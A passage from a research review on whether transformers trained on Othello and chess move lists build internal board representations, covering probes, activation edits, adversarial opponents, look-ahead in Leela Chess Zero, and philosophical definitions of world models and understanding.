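After training on ten examples, the network gives most inputs the same answer. With more examples, it distinguishes between inputs better, but it also increasingly gives different answers to move lists that lead to the same board. It seems to learn partly about individual move lists, since a network that generalised by board would give those lists the same answer.

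### Counting discs and comparing halves of the board

Random answers are an unusual task, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three properties of the board. The first is whether there are more black discs than white ones. The second is whether Black has more discs in the top half of the board or the bottom half, and the third is whether Black has more discs along the edge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

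| Network | Majority: untrained → pretrained | Halves: untrained → pretrained | Edge: untrained → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 → 79.2 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 81.6 → 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 → 90.1 | 86.4 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 → 95.6 | 85.5 → 96.5 | 96.7 → 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6 → 93.7 | 88.8 → 93.1 | 95.2 → 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 → 97.0 | 89.1 → 97.6 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

Pretraining helped every network on every task. It cut the transformer's error rate on the majority task from 24.6% to 4.4%. This task depends on who owns each disc, so the transformer very probably reused some of what it had learned about flips.

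These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks". Vafa and colleagues argue that the two experiments are consistent, because networks with better bias scores also did better on the three tasks. They divide the respecting-state score by 1 minus the distinguishing-state score, and report that this ratio's correlations with accuracy are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

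However, they report the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. The untrained RNN is an outlier, with a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. Without it, the correlations are about −0.55, −0.49 and −0.43, still negative. The bias scores therefore don't predict how well these networks learn other tasks about the board.

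The three tasks may understate what the networks can reuse. All three are about black discs, but Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" or "yours". If these networks do the same, they have to account for whose turn it is before they can answer. Asking whether the player to move has more discs would be a fairer test. The random-answer test avoids this problem because it only compares answers, regardless of how a network labels the discs.

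### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by board, they may generalise by something simpler, the set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that they group boards that share this set, because predicting the next move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

Suppose A1 is the only empty square and White is to move. A2 is black and A3 is white, so White can play A1 and outflank A2. No other move is possible, whoever owns the other 61 discs. Now compare two versions of this position that differ only at E7:

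| | Board 1 | Board 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc on E7 | black | white |
| Black discs | 32 | 31 |
| White discs | 31 | 32 |
| Legal moves | A1 | A1 |
| More discs | Black | White |

A network that kept only the legal moves would predict the next move perfectly on both boards, but it could not determine which player has more discs. Tracking a disc like E7 is more useful earlier in the game, when the disc may affect a later move.

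Vafa and colleagues first tested the idea by fine-tuning networks pretrained on 1 million games to output the whole board. The Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board still frequently matched those on the real board.

This would happen to some extent wherever the errors fell. If a network gets each square right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right on only about 53% of boards. Many wrong discs will not affect any legal move, as with E7. To show that the networks are more accurate on the squares that affect legal moves, researchers would have to compare the networks' errors with the same number of errors placed at random.

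In a second test, Vafa and colleagues split the distinguishing score by whether two different boards have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest. The other four networks also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. The researchers conclude that the networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same.

But merging boards with the same legal moves can explain very little of the transformer's low score. Its score for all pairs is 0.624, almost the same as for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the total. Without them, the trained transformer would still score far below the untrained one's 0.843. It may also merge boards whose legal moves are only similar, but the split doesn't test this. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble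 each other in other ways too, and only a comparison with untrained networks could show how much of the gap comes from learning to predict moves.

### What fine-tuning measures

These networks appear to have learned Othello well. In the paper's table of results, the transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, and the other networks' top choices were legal at least 99.2% of the time. The main text gives about 90%, which would make the networks worse than the championship model, but this figure seems to date from an earlier round of experiments with less training data. In that round, the transformer's top choice was legal 91.5% of the time and its bias scores were 0.668 and 0.593, so the scores barely changed as it became much better at Othello.

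A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment, in which a transformer trained on planetary motion had failed to learn the law of gravity from examples of the force. A linear probe on the original network's activations gave values that correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning, the network's own answers correlated at only 0.05, and its encoding of speed and distance had weakened. (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead attribute the original failure to how the network was trained, including the division of space into thousands of unrelated tokens.)

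Internò and colleagues did not test Othello, but their result is a reason not to treat a low bias score as evidence that a network does not represent the board. Fine-tuning adjusts whatever reduces the error fastest. In the random-answer test, the last move or the set of filled squares may separate 100 examples just as well as the board does, so training on those examples does little to favor the board.

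Vafa and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they set out to test how a network learns, not what it encodes. Their result is compatible with the accurate probes and successful edits described earlier, because a network can encode the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it by default when learning a new task. So far, though, the evidence comes from different networks. The transformer in the fine-tuning test has 12 layers and 768 numbers in its residual stream, while the probes and edits were mostly applied to Othello-GPT. Running all three tests on one network would make the case much stronger. Probing that network again after fine-tuning could also help show whether the board was still encoded but unused or had been partly overwritten.

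The training task may affect how readily a network reuses its board. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games, and the networks used one encoding of the board for both. But both games required the board from the start, which is very different from adding a new task afterwards with 100 examples.

Another approach is to change what the network has to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This encourages it to compress the past into a short summary that is sufficient for predicting the future. In Othello, the board and whose turn it is would be such a summary, so two move orders that lead to the same position should produce more similar activations. If the method works as intended, it should raise the score for respecting state.

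## Evidence from chess models

Chess provides a second test of whether a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board internally and uses that representation. The chess work also includes networks trained on human games, whereas most of the successful edits in Othello were made to networks trained on random games.

### How chess differs from Othello

An Othello disc stays on its square and can change colour, while a chess piece moves between squares and can be captured. Most chess moves change only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, so the board is easier to update than in Othello. But each square has 13 possible contents instead of three, because it can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour.

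Whether a move is legal is harder to work out, because it depends on how the piece moves, whether other pieces block its path, and whether the move would leave the player's own king under attack. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between them are empty. The knight is "pinned" and cannot move, because any move would expose the king to the rook. A rule that checks only the piece, its path and its destination would miss this, though it is usually right. An exact rule must also account for the king's position and the pieces that could attack it.

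The notation determines how much of the board the network has to work out for itself. Here is the same bishop move in the two common forms:

| Notation | Move | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | f1b5 | both squares | the type of piece |
| Standard | Bb5 | the type of piece and the landing square | the square it left |

A network trained on UCI notation has to trace a piece back to its square at the start of the game to identify it. In standard notation, a move such as Bb5 gives the piece type, but the network has to infer which bishop moved and therefore which square is now empty.

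### Testing a network with prompts

Toshniwal and colleagues prompt the network with a move's starting square and check whether it completes the move legally. The test relies on UCI notation, which begins each move with its starting square. In standard notation, a prompt of "B" would not specify which bishop should move.

The researchers also tested whether the network could locate a piece, separately from whether it could predict where the piece could go. During training, they inserted a letter for the piece type before some moves, chosen at random. At test time, they gave the network an ordinary UCI game followed by a single letter, such as "N" for knight, and it had to output the square of a knight that could move. After training on 200,000 games, the network was correct every time for the type of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for another type.

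Finding a legal landing square was harder. This table shows how many errors a network trained on plain UCI games, without the added letters, made in 1,000 positions. Each position was between 51 and 100 moves into a game, and the prompt named a movable piece other than the one that moved next:

| Training games | Piece cannot move that way | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
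| 15,000 | 173 | 90 | 80 |
| 50,000 | 15 | 54 | 72 |
| 200,000 | 4 | 26 | 49 |

With more data, the network almost stopped confusing one type of piece with another, but it still made more than half as many errors involving the king as before. These errors were mainly of two kinds. In 31 cases, the king moved to an attacked square. In 16, the king was already in check and the network moved another piece without ending the check, which happened in about half of all such positions. So the network learned which type of piece is on a square much more completely than it learned the rule against leaving the king in check, which requires combining information from all over the board. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, some of which forced moves that a good player would never make.

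### A board inside a network trained on human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen looked for a representation of the board in a chess model's activations. A shortage of data may have limited the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. To avoid this problem, Karvonen trained the chess model on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as the Othello championship collection contained.

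The networks read standard notation one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, so they even had to learn that "N", "f" and "3" together describe a move. The smaller network, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the larger, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, did so 99.8% of the time. They also played reasonably well, scoring 46% and 64% respectively against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1300. Memorization cannot explain these results, because all 100 sampled games had left the training data by the tenth turn.

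Karvonen trained linear probes to sort each square into the 13 classes, with the pieces labelled "mine" and "yours". The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through both networks, so the larger one took twice as many layers to reach a peak that was only slightly higher.

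To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. Suppose the network's next move would be the pawn from c2 to c3. The edit subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, while the text of the game stays the same. The network then produces five new moves, and each one counts as a success if it would be legal with the pawn gone. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions:

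| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The rise from about 41% to 92% is less impressive than it looks. The unedited network fails mainly because it keeps moving the deleted piece. An edit that only discouraged the network from moving that piece would fix most of these failures, since most other moves stay legal.

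After the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal with the piece removed, but only 85.4% were legal on the real board, where the piece remained. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving the queen from d3 to the vacated square c2. Without the edit, this was true of at most 0.1% of moves. At least some of the time, then, the edited network moves as if the square were empty, so the edit does more than suppress one piece.

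Still, the edits were less clean than those in Othello. About 8% of the moves were illegal even on the altered board. The probe's reading of nearby pawns also became less distinct after the edit, so the subtraction probably disturbed the model's representation of other squares.

### The network also estimates the players' skill

In human games, the next move depends on who is playing as well as on the position. Karvonen trained another probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and about 70% on random networks.

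To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the network should make it play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make it play like a weaker one. The table shows the score against Stockfish over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win:

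| Network and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The larger network's score had the largest gain, rising from 16.7% to 43.2%, a factor of 2.6. A likely explanation is that 20 random moves look like very weak play, so the network then predicts weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

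These results support the earlier suggestion that a network trained on human games may give different predictions for identical boards because the moves that led there hold clues about the players' skill.

### Opponents that try to provoke an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity reached a much more negative conclusion. They call a network "sound" if its top choice is legal after every possible legal game, and they look for counterexamples by having it play against an opponent designed to make it fail. The opponent plays White, makes only legal moves, and wins if the network replies with an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

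They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each network had 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and the games were in UCI notation. Three datasets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish, and about 16 million of the human games that Karvonen had used. The basic objective was to predict the next token, and another was to predict an even distribution over all legal continuations. The other two added a board probe to each of these and trained it together with the network.

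The strongest opponent looks one move ahead. After the game so far, $s$, it tries every legal move $a$ and finds the illegal reply to which the network $M$ gives the highest probability. It then plays the move for which this probability is greatest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \text{legal}(s)} \ \max_{a' \,\notin\, \text{legal}(sa)} M(a' \mid sa)$$

The table shows how five opponents did against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games. Each played 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings in the training data:

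| How the opponent chooses its move | Games in which the network failed |
|---|---|
| The network's own top choice | 17% |
| The legal move the network ranks lowest | 52% |
| The move that makes the board probe most wrong | 54% |
| Random | 67% |
| The search for illegal replies | 97% |

The same network's moves were legal 99.86% of the time in ordinary held-out games. The 97% result shows that this accuracy does not guarantee legal moves against a determined opponent, but the two figures are more consistent than they look. Games against the strongest opponent lasted 52 moves on average, which gave the opponent, playing White, about 26 turns. If it had 25 legal moves on each turn, it would have examined about 650 positions. At an error rate of 0.14%, the network would make an illegal move in about one of those positions, even if the opponent had not been steering towards difficult ones.

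Many of the failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended, rather than illegal moves. Against the strongest opponent, the network made an illegal move in about 45% of games and wrongly predicted the end of the game in about 50%. A wrong ending is still a mistake about the rules, because these random games ended only by checkmate, stalemate or a compulsory draw.

The 67% for random moves is harder to interpret. Illegal moves account for 9 percentage points and wrong endings for 16, but the published breakdown does not explain the other 42. Game length may be one cause. The researchers trained only on games of up to 150 moves, but random games usually last much longer (328 moves on average in the benchmark by Walker and Lyons). Many of the researchers' networks failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves.

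Balogh and Jelasity take these late failures as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board that works for games of any length. A simpler explanation is that this type of network adds a learned vector to its input for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the limit. When the researchers repeated the study with 24 LLaMA-type networks, which encode sequence position differently, some could still make legal moves past move 150. These networks were even easier to defeat overall, so the broader finding doesn't depend on one architecture.

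### Networks trained on human games

The networks that learned from large sets of human or Stockfish games seemed much more robust. The strongest opponent defeated the next-token network trained on Lichess games less than 40% of the time. But this was in games that began with familiar openings, and the network's own strong moves tend to keep the game in familiar territory. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves, the network failed more often:

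| Opening | Random opponent | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11% | under 40% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

This resembles the failure of Othello-GPT's championship model when researchers replaced some of its moves. A lack of data could explain that failure, but the Lichess network was trained on about 16 million games, and its results suggest that even a large set of human games leaves gaps in a network's knowledge of the rules.

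Skill estimates are unlikely to explain these illegal moves. A network that classifies its opponent as a beginner might predict bad moves, but the beginners in its training data made only legal ones.

Training on all the legal moves at once had one benefit, which was to raise the average length of a game against the strongest opponent from 52 moves to 81 when the training data was the 10 million random games. Training the probe together with the network barely changed how often the network failed, even though the probe then decoded the board state almost perfectly.

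### Testing whether the probed board drives the predictions

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from several results that, in most of their networks, the board state the probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next token.

The opponent that tries to mislead the probe made it less accurate, but defeated the network trained on 10 million random games less often than random moves did. If the network's predictions depended on the probed board, one would expect errors in that board to cause illegal moves.

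The illegal moves were also rarely legal on the probed board, although they should have been if the network followed the rules but had the wrong board. Of the illegal moves that the probe-misleading opponent provoked, only 14% were legal on the probed board for the network trained on 10 million random games, and 19% for the Lichess network. The share was higher, 26% to 58%, for networks trained on the smallest datasets, so the probed board may explain more of their mistakes.

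A third test compares gradients at the network's final activations, just before the network converts them into a prediction. The researchers computed the direction in which these activations would have to change to reduce the error of the next-token prediction, and the direction that would reduce the error of the probe. The two directions were almost at right angles in every network, with average cosine similarities between 0 and 0.034. The researchers infer that next-token prediction and the probe use independent parts of the activations.

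Finally, they compared three sets of moves: those legal on the real board, those legal on the probed board, and those the network gives a probability of at least 1%. In networks trained together with a probe to predict the next token, the first two sets matched but the third was clearly different. The 1% threshold counts rarely played legal moves as rejected, and they had criticised this kind of threshold in earlier work.

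### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | standard, by character | UCI, by square |
| Training games | 16 million human | six sets, including the same human games |
| Layer probed | every layer | last layer only |
| Labels | mine / yours | white / black |
| Squares read correctly | 99.1–99.6% | 95.5% (10 million random), 97.0% (human) |
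| What the researcher changes | activations | the opponent's moves |
| Measure | share of legal moves after an edit | any error during a game |

(The accuracy figures for Balogh and Jelasity are for next-token networks whose probes the researchers trained afterwards.)

Training data cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, because the two studies share a dataset. The layer is a much more likely reason. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network one layer at a time. After an edit in layer 0, only 7.7% of the moves were legal on the altered board. The share rose to 73.4% for layer 3 and 85.5% for layer 4, then fell to 56.8% for layer 6 and 42.5% for layer 7.

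An edit in layer 4 worked almost as well as edits in several layers, but an edit in the last layer was no better than leaving the network alone (41.0%). Edits to Othello networks also failed in the last layers. Chawla and colleagues describe a change that late as "effectively a late output remapping", because it can no longer affect the computation that produced the prediction. If Karvonen had tested only the last layer, the results would have suggested that the network did not use its internal board state.

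The gradient test has a similar problem. Leaving out a normalisation step, the network computes its final scores as $Ux$, where $U$ is the unembedding, and each probe computes $W_s x$ for a square $s$. The two gradients are then

$$g_{\text{move}} = U^\top (q - y), \qquad g_{\text{board}} = \sum_s W_s^\top (p_s - b_s)$$

where $q$ and $p_s$ are the predicted probabilities, and $y$ and $b_s$ are the correct answers. The first gradient is a sum of the directions for moves, and the second is a sum of the directions for pieces. They point the same way only if the network represents moves and pieces along the same directions at the very end.

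Checking whether a move is legal means combining several conditions, which requires non-linear steps. No layers remain after $x$ to perform them, so a network that relies on its board must have finished using it by then. The board that the probe finds at $x$ is probably a leftover copy, so nearly perpendicular gradients are expected whether or not the network used the board earlier.

This also suggests why training the probe with the network had so little effect on legality. The extra objective rewarded an accurate board in the last layer, where it is too late to affect the move. Attaching the probe to a middle layer would have been a better test of whether a more accurate board leads to fewer illegal moves.

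The choice of labels may have added to the problem, since linear probes on Othello-GPT did much better with "mine" and "yours" than with colours. An accuracy of 95.5% means about three wrong squares per board, while Karvonen's probes got about one square wrong in every two to four boards. Some of the errors that the probe-misleading opponent provoked may therefore have been errors of the probe alone. This can't explain the results for the jointly trained probes, which were almost perfect despite using colours.

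Notation probably matters less, although nobody has tested this directly. Standard notation names the piece in each move, which could help both the network and the probe. But Toshniwal and colleagues' networks located pieces almost perfectly from UCI games, so UCI does not prevent a network from tracking pieces.

Similar networks can also look very different because the measures of success differ. Karvonen measures the share of moves that are legal, while Balogh and Jelasity count a game as failed if the network makes any illegal move. Karvonen's edited network makes legal moves 92% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get through 25 moves without a mistake only 12% of the time, so it would fail nearly every game by Balogh and Jelasity's measure. The network that lost 97% of its games is excellent by Karvonen's measure, since 99.86% of its moves are legal in normal play.

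The two main findings are therefore compatible, because a network can use a board in its middle layers and still make illegal moves that a clever opponent can find. The evidence for a causal board is stronger than the evidence against one, because Karvonen changed the activations and Balogh and Jelasity did not. But Balogh and Jelasity's results show that an accurate board is not enough for legal play. Their networks often tried to move pieces that could not move or broke rules such as the ban on placing the two kings next to each other. The networks trained on random games had particular trouble with king moves, as Toshniwal and colleagues' network did. These errors suggest that the problem may lie in how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, where it could have many rules that work in most positions but don't cover every way of attacking a king. This is a conjecture, since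 none of the three studies traces individual neurons.

### An experiment that would decide

Balogh and Jelasity have released their networks, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could train probes with relative labels on every layer, then delete or add pieces in the middle layers. The best moves to score would be those of other pieces that the edit makes legal or illegal. In the pinned knight example, deleting the rook on e8 should make the knight's moves legal, which an edit that merely discouraged the use of one piece could not do. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether the edit's direction matters.

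The games that the networks lost would provide a second test. Just before an illegal move, researchers could read the board from the middle layers and correct any wrong squares. If the network then stopped choosing the illegal move, the wrong board must have caused it. If the board was already right, the fault would lie in how the network chooses moves from the board. If edits in the middle layers had no effect even in ordinary positions, Balogh and Jelasity would be right about these networks.

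### Chess networks that receive the board

Some chess networks take the current position as input, so they don't need to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Researchers instead ask whether these networks look ahead to future moves or only recognise patterns that usually call for a certain move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They switched off the engine's search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

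Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle but replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect on average. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a random network. This is good evidence of look-ahead on hard puzzles, but they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position or compares several lines of play.

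*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of the player's third and fourth moves, and some evidence that the network considers two alternative lines. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. For example, one attention head mattered mostly when the opponent replied by capturing on the square where the first move had landed, and more so when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concedes that these methods cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

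Look-ahead can also find the right move without determining the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the choice at an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. The signs of look-ahead were nearly as strong in these puzzles as in the ones the network solved. Pushing the activations away from a preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

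Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the result of the look-ahead. This is plausible, but the same push also solved 34.4% of a separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so a network that favours aggressive moves will do better at puzzles generally. Some of the recovered solutions may come from this general improvement rather than from restoring a solution that had been overridden.

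A newer version of the network has similar blind spots. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They broke down the network's computation into thousands of features and traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on defending a pawn. Some of the features they describe follow exact rules, such as marking the squares a knight can reach. Others represent tactical ideas and match their descriptions less reliably. One that seems to mark checkmate threats by the opponent's queen fitted that description 67% of the time it was active.

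## What should count as an internal model and not a shortcut

Researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model, because they define the term differently. At least four definitions are in use, and a network can meet one but not another.

### Four definitions

Chawla and colleagues' working definition is a representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state. Taken literally, this is very weak, since a network that only stored its list of moves would qualify. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate the problem with block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. In practice, Li, Nanda, Chawla and their colleagues also require that a small probe can read the state and that edits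 to it change the predicted moves to match.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define recovery of the rules by behaviour alone. A network recovers the rules if it accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible history.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) look at how a network learns. They define a world model as a set of states and a map $\phi$ from each input to its state. A task fits the world model if its answers depend only on the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats another on average over all conceivable tasks, so a method that is better at some tasks must be worse at others. A network that has learned the board should therefore favour answers that depend only on the board.

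The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the most demanding definition in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). Drawing on several definitions from the literature, she says a world model should capture something causal, be abstract or compressed, take little work to use ("algorithmically efficient"), and be relevant to the agent's tasks. Chawla and colleagues require much less, although they cite Mitchell in support of their definition.

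Mitchell also borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Othello-GPT is at least like an orrery, since it tracks the board as moves arrive. Researchers can also use it somewhat like a simulator, by editing its internal board to test, for example, what White could play if D5 were white. The network's output is usually correct after such an edit, but only a researcher with access to the activations can make one.

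| Requirement | Networks that meet it | Networks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Readable state that affects the moves | synthetic model; Karvonen's chess networks, with less precise edits | one-layer Othello networks |
| Exactly the legal moves after every history | synthetic model, very nearly | championship model; chess networks facing hostile opponents |
| New tasks learned by board position | pretrained Othello networks in part, since pretraining helps them count discs | the same networks, when the answers are random |
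| Compact, general procedure | none shown so far | Othello-GPT, if Lin and colleagues are right |

The definitions can also conflict over a single pair of positions, such as the two late-game boards that differ only in the disc on E7. A network that represented both boards identically would pass the behavioural test but fail the tests based on probes or new tasks.

### Whether many local rules can be an abstract model

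Mitchell was not impressed by the original two-layer probes, but took the linear ones more seriously after trying and failing, with collaborators, to disprove the result. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell accepts that the encoded board is causal and relevant to the task, but questions whether it is abstract and efficient. Mitchell argues that if Lin and colleagues are right that many local rules compute the board, the encoded board is neither, and Othello-GPT is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery.

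Having many rules does not show that a model is inefficient, because a model can be easy to use without being short to describe. A lookup table is very easy to use despite being very long, while a short simulator may be slow. Mitchell explains efficiency as ease of use, and the encoded board does well by that measure because later layers can read any square with one weighted sum and check hundreds of line patterns at once.

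Mitchell argues that the model is not abstract because it could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. But any network with Othello-GPT's vocabulary would fail on that board, whatever procedure it had learned, because the vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares. An orrery has a similar limit, since adding a planet requires new gears.

A fairer test would keep the 8×8 board and remove every training game in which a rare line pattern, such as a long diagonal, appears at any point. Removing only the games in which someone plays the move would train the network not to predict that move. A network that has learned a general rule for outflanking should predict the right move when the pattern first appears, while one with a separate rule for each pattern should miss it. The missing-opening test left the same line patterns in other games.

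### Whether the network represents the board

According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream theories of representation hold that activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it, influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and can misrepresent it. Probes provide evidence for the first condition and edits for the second. Millière and Buckner tentatively conclude that transformers can acquire world models, at least in toy domains.

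Their discussion of Othello-GPT does not address misrepresentation, which is the hardest condition to establish. Editing the encoding makes it wrong, but the researcher causes that error. The A4 neuron makes its own errors, but later layers corrected them in the games that Lin and colleagues' case study traced. The network's illegal moves would be better evidence if they were legal on the board that a probe reads from the middle layers, because the network would then be acting on a mistaken board. Balogh and Jelasity ran a version of this test in chess, but it cannot show whether the network acts on a mistaken board, because they read the board only from the last layer.

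Millière and Buckner also expect networks to learn shortcuts until the shortcuts stop reducing the error, and suggest that a world model would then require a substantial reorganisation. They compare this with modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A small transformer trained on this task first memorises its training examples, and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

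Shortcuts and world models may not be alternatives, although this section's heading and the title of The Gradient's essay on the Othello-GPT experiments, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, present them that way. Othello-GPT seems to encode a board that local rules help to compute. A network could build such a board gradually, with each new rule making it a little more accurate, without first abandoning its shortcuts.

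### Whether the network understands the game

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn proposes four conditions for understanding. The system must contain an adequate model of its target, and the model must track the property in question without memorising it. Stable "bridge principles", such as the convention that each token stands for one square, must connect the model to the target. Finally, the system must be able to use the model to derive the property. Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT understands the game and the state of the board.

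The second half of this conclusion does not fit Freeborn's own account of derivation. Under that account, the system's own outputs must amount to claims about the property, and probes that a researcher trains afterwards do not count. Othello-GPT outputs only moves. It may therefore understand which moves are legal, but none of its outputs amounts to a claim about who owns D4.

Freeborn suggests two ways to test for memorisation. One is to check that predictions stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as reordering moves without changing the final board. The synthetic model passes nearly every time and the championship model fails. The other is to check whether the model compresses its data:

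$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the length of the model in bits, $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the data once the model is known, and $L(D)$ is the length of a plain list. Freeborn does not calculate these lengths for Othello-GPT, but they can be roughly estimated. A plain list of 20 million games takes about 7 billion bits, at 5.9 bits per move. With the network's predictions, each move takes about 2.9 bits, so the games take 3.5 billion. The weights add 0.8 billion at 32 bits each, which brings the total to 4.3 billion, well below 7 billion. The championship model's weights, by contrast, take about 20 times as many bits as its training games. The weights would probably work at lower precision, so these figures exaggerate the model's length.

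A network of local rules could pass both tests. Freeborn therefore has a separate standard, unification, which requires evidence for one part of a model to support the other parts. According to the "fractured understanding hypothesis", deep learning tends to produce patchworks of local rules rather than unified models. Training finds these patchworks easily, and once they have made the error small, there is little pressure on the network to reorganise.

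Freeborn's Othello example is that the network encodes "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The example is weak because the rules for legal moves also depend on whose discs they are. The A4 neuron, which Freeborn does not discuss, fits the hypothesis much better. Removing a line pattern from the training games would test the hypothesis directly, by showing whether learning about one line improves predictions on another.

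### Three meanings of "heuristic"

A rule is local if it checks only a small part of the input. It is approximate if it is sometimes wrong on inputs like those in training. It is brittle if it becomes less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. People use "heuristic" for all three, but a local rule need not be approximate or brittle:

| Rule | Local | Approximate | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 is legal if it is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine" (columns numbered from 0) | yes | no | no |
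| In Othello without flips, a disc on a certain square is always black | yes | no | yes |
| Look one digit ahead for a carry, when adding two longer numbers | yes | yes | no |
| A photo with a ruler in it shows a malignant lesion | yes | yes | yes |

The C0 rule follows from the rules of the game, so it holds even on boards that no game can reach. The second rule holds in every legal game of a variant that Brodjian and colleagues tested, but fails if someone changes the disc's colour. The last comes from a medical classifier that Mitchell describes. In its training photos, lesions next to rulers were more often malignant.

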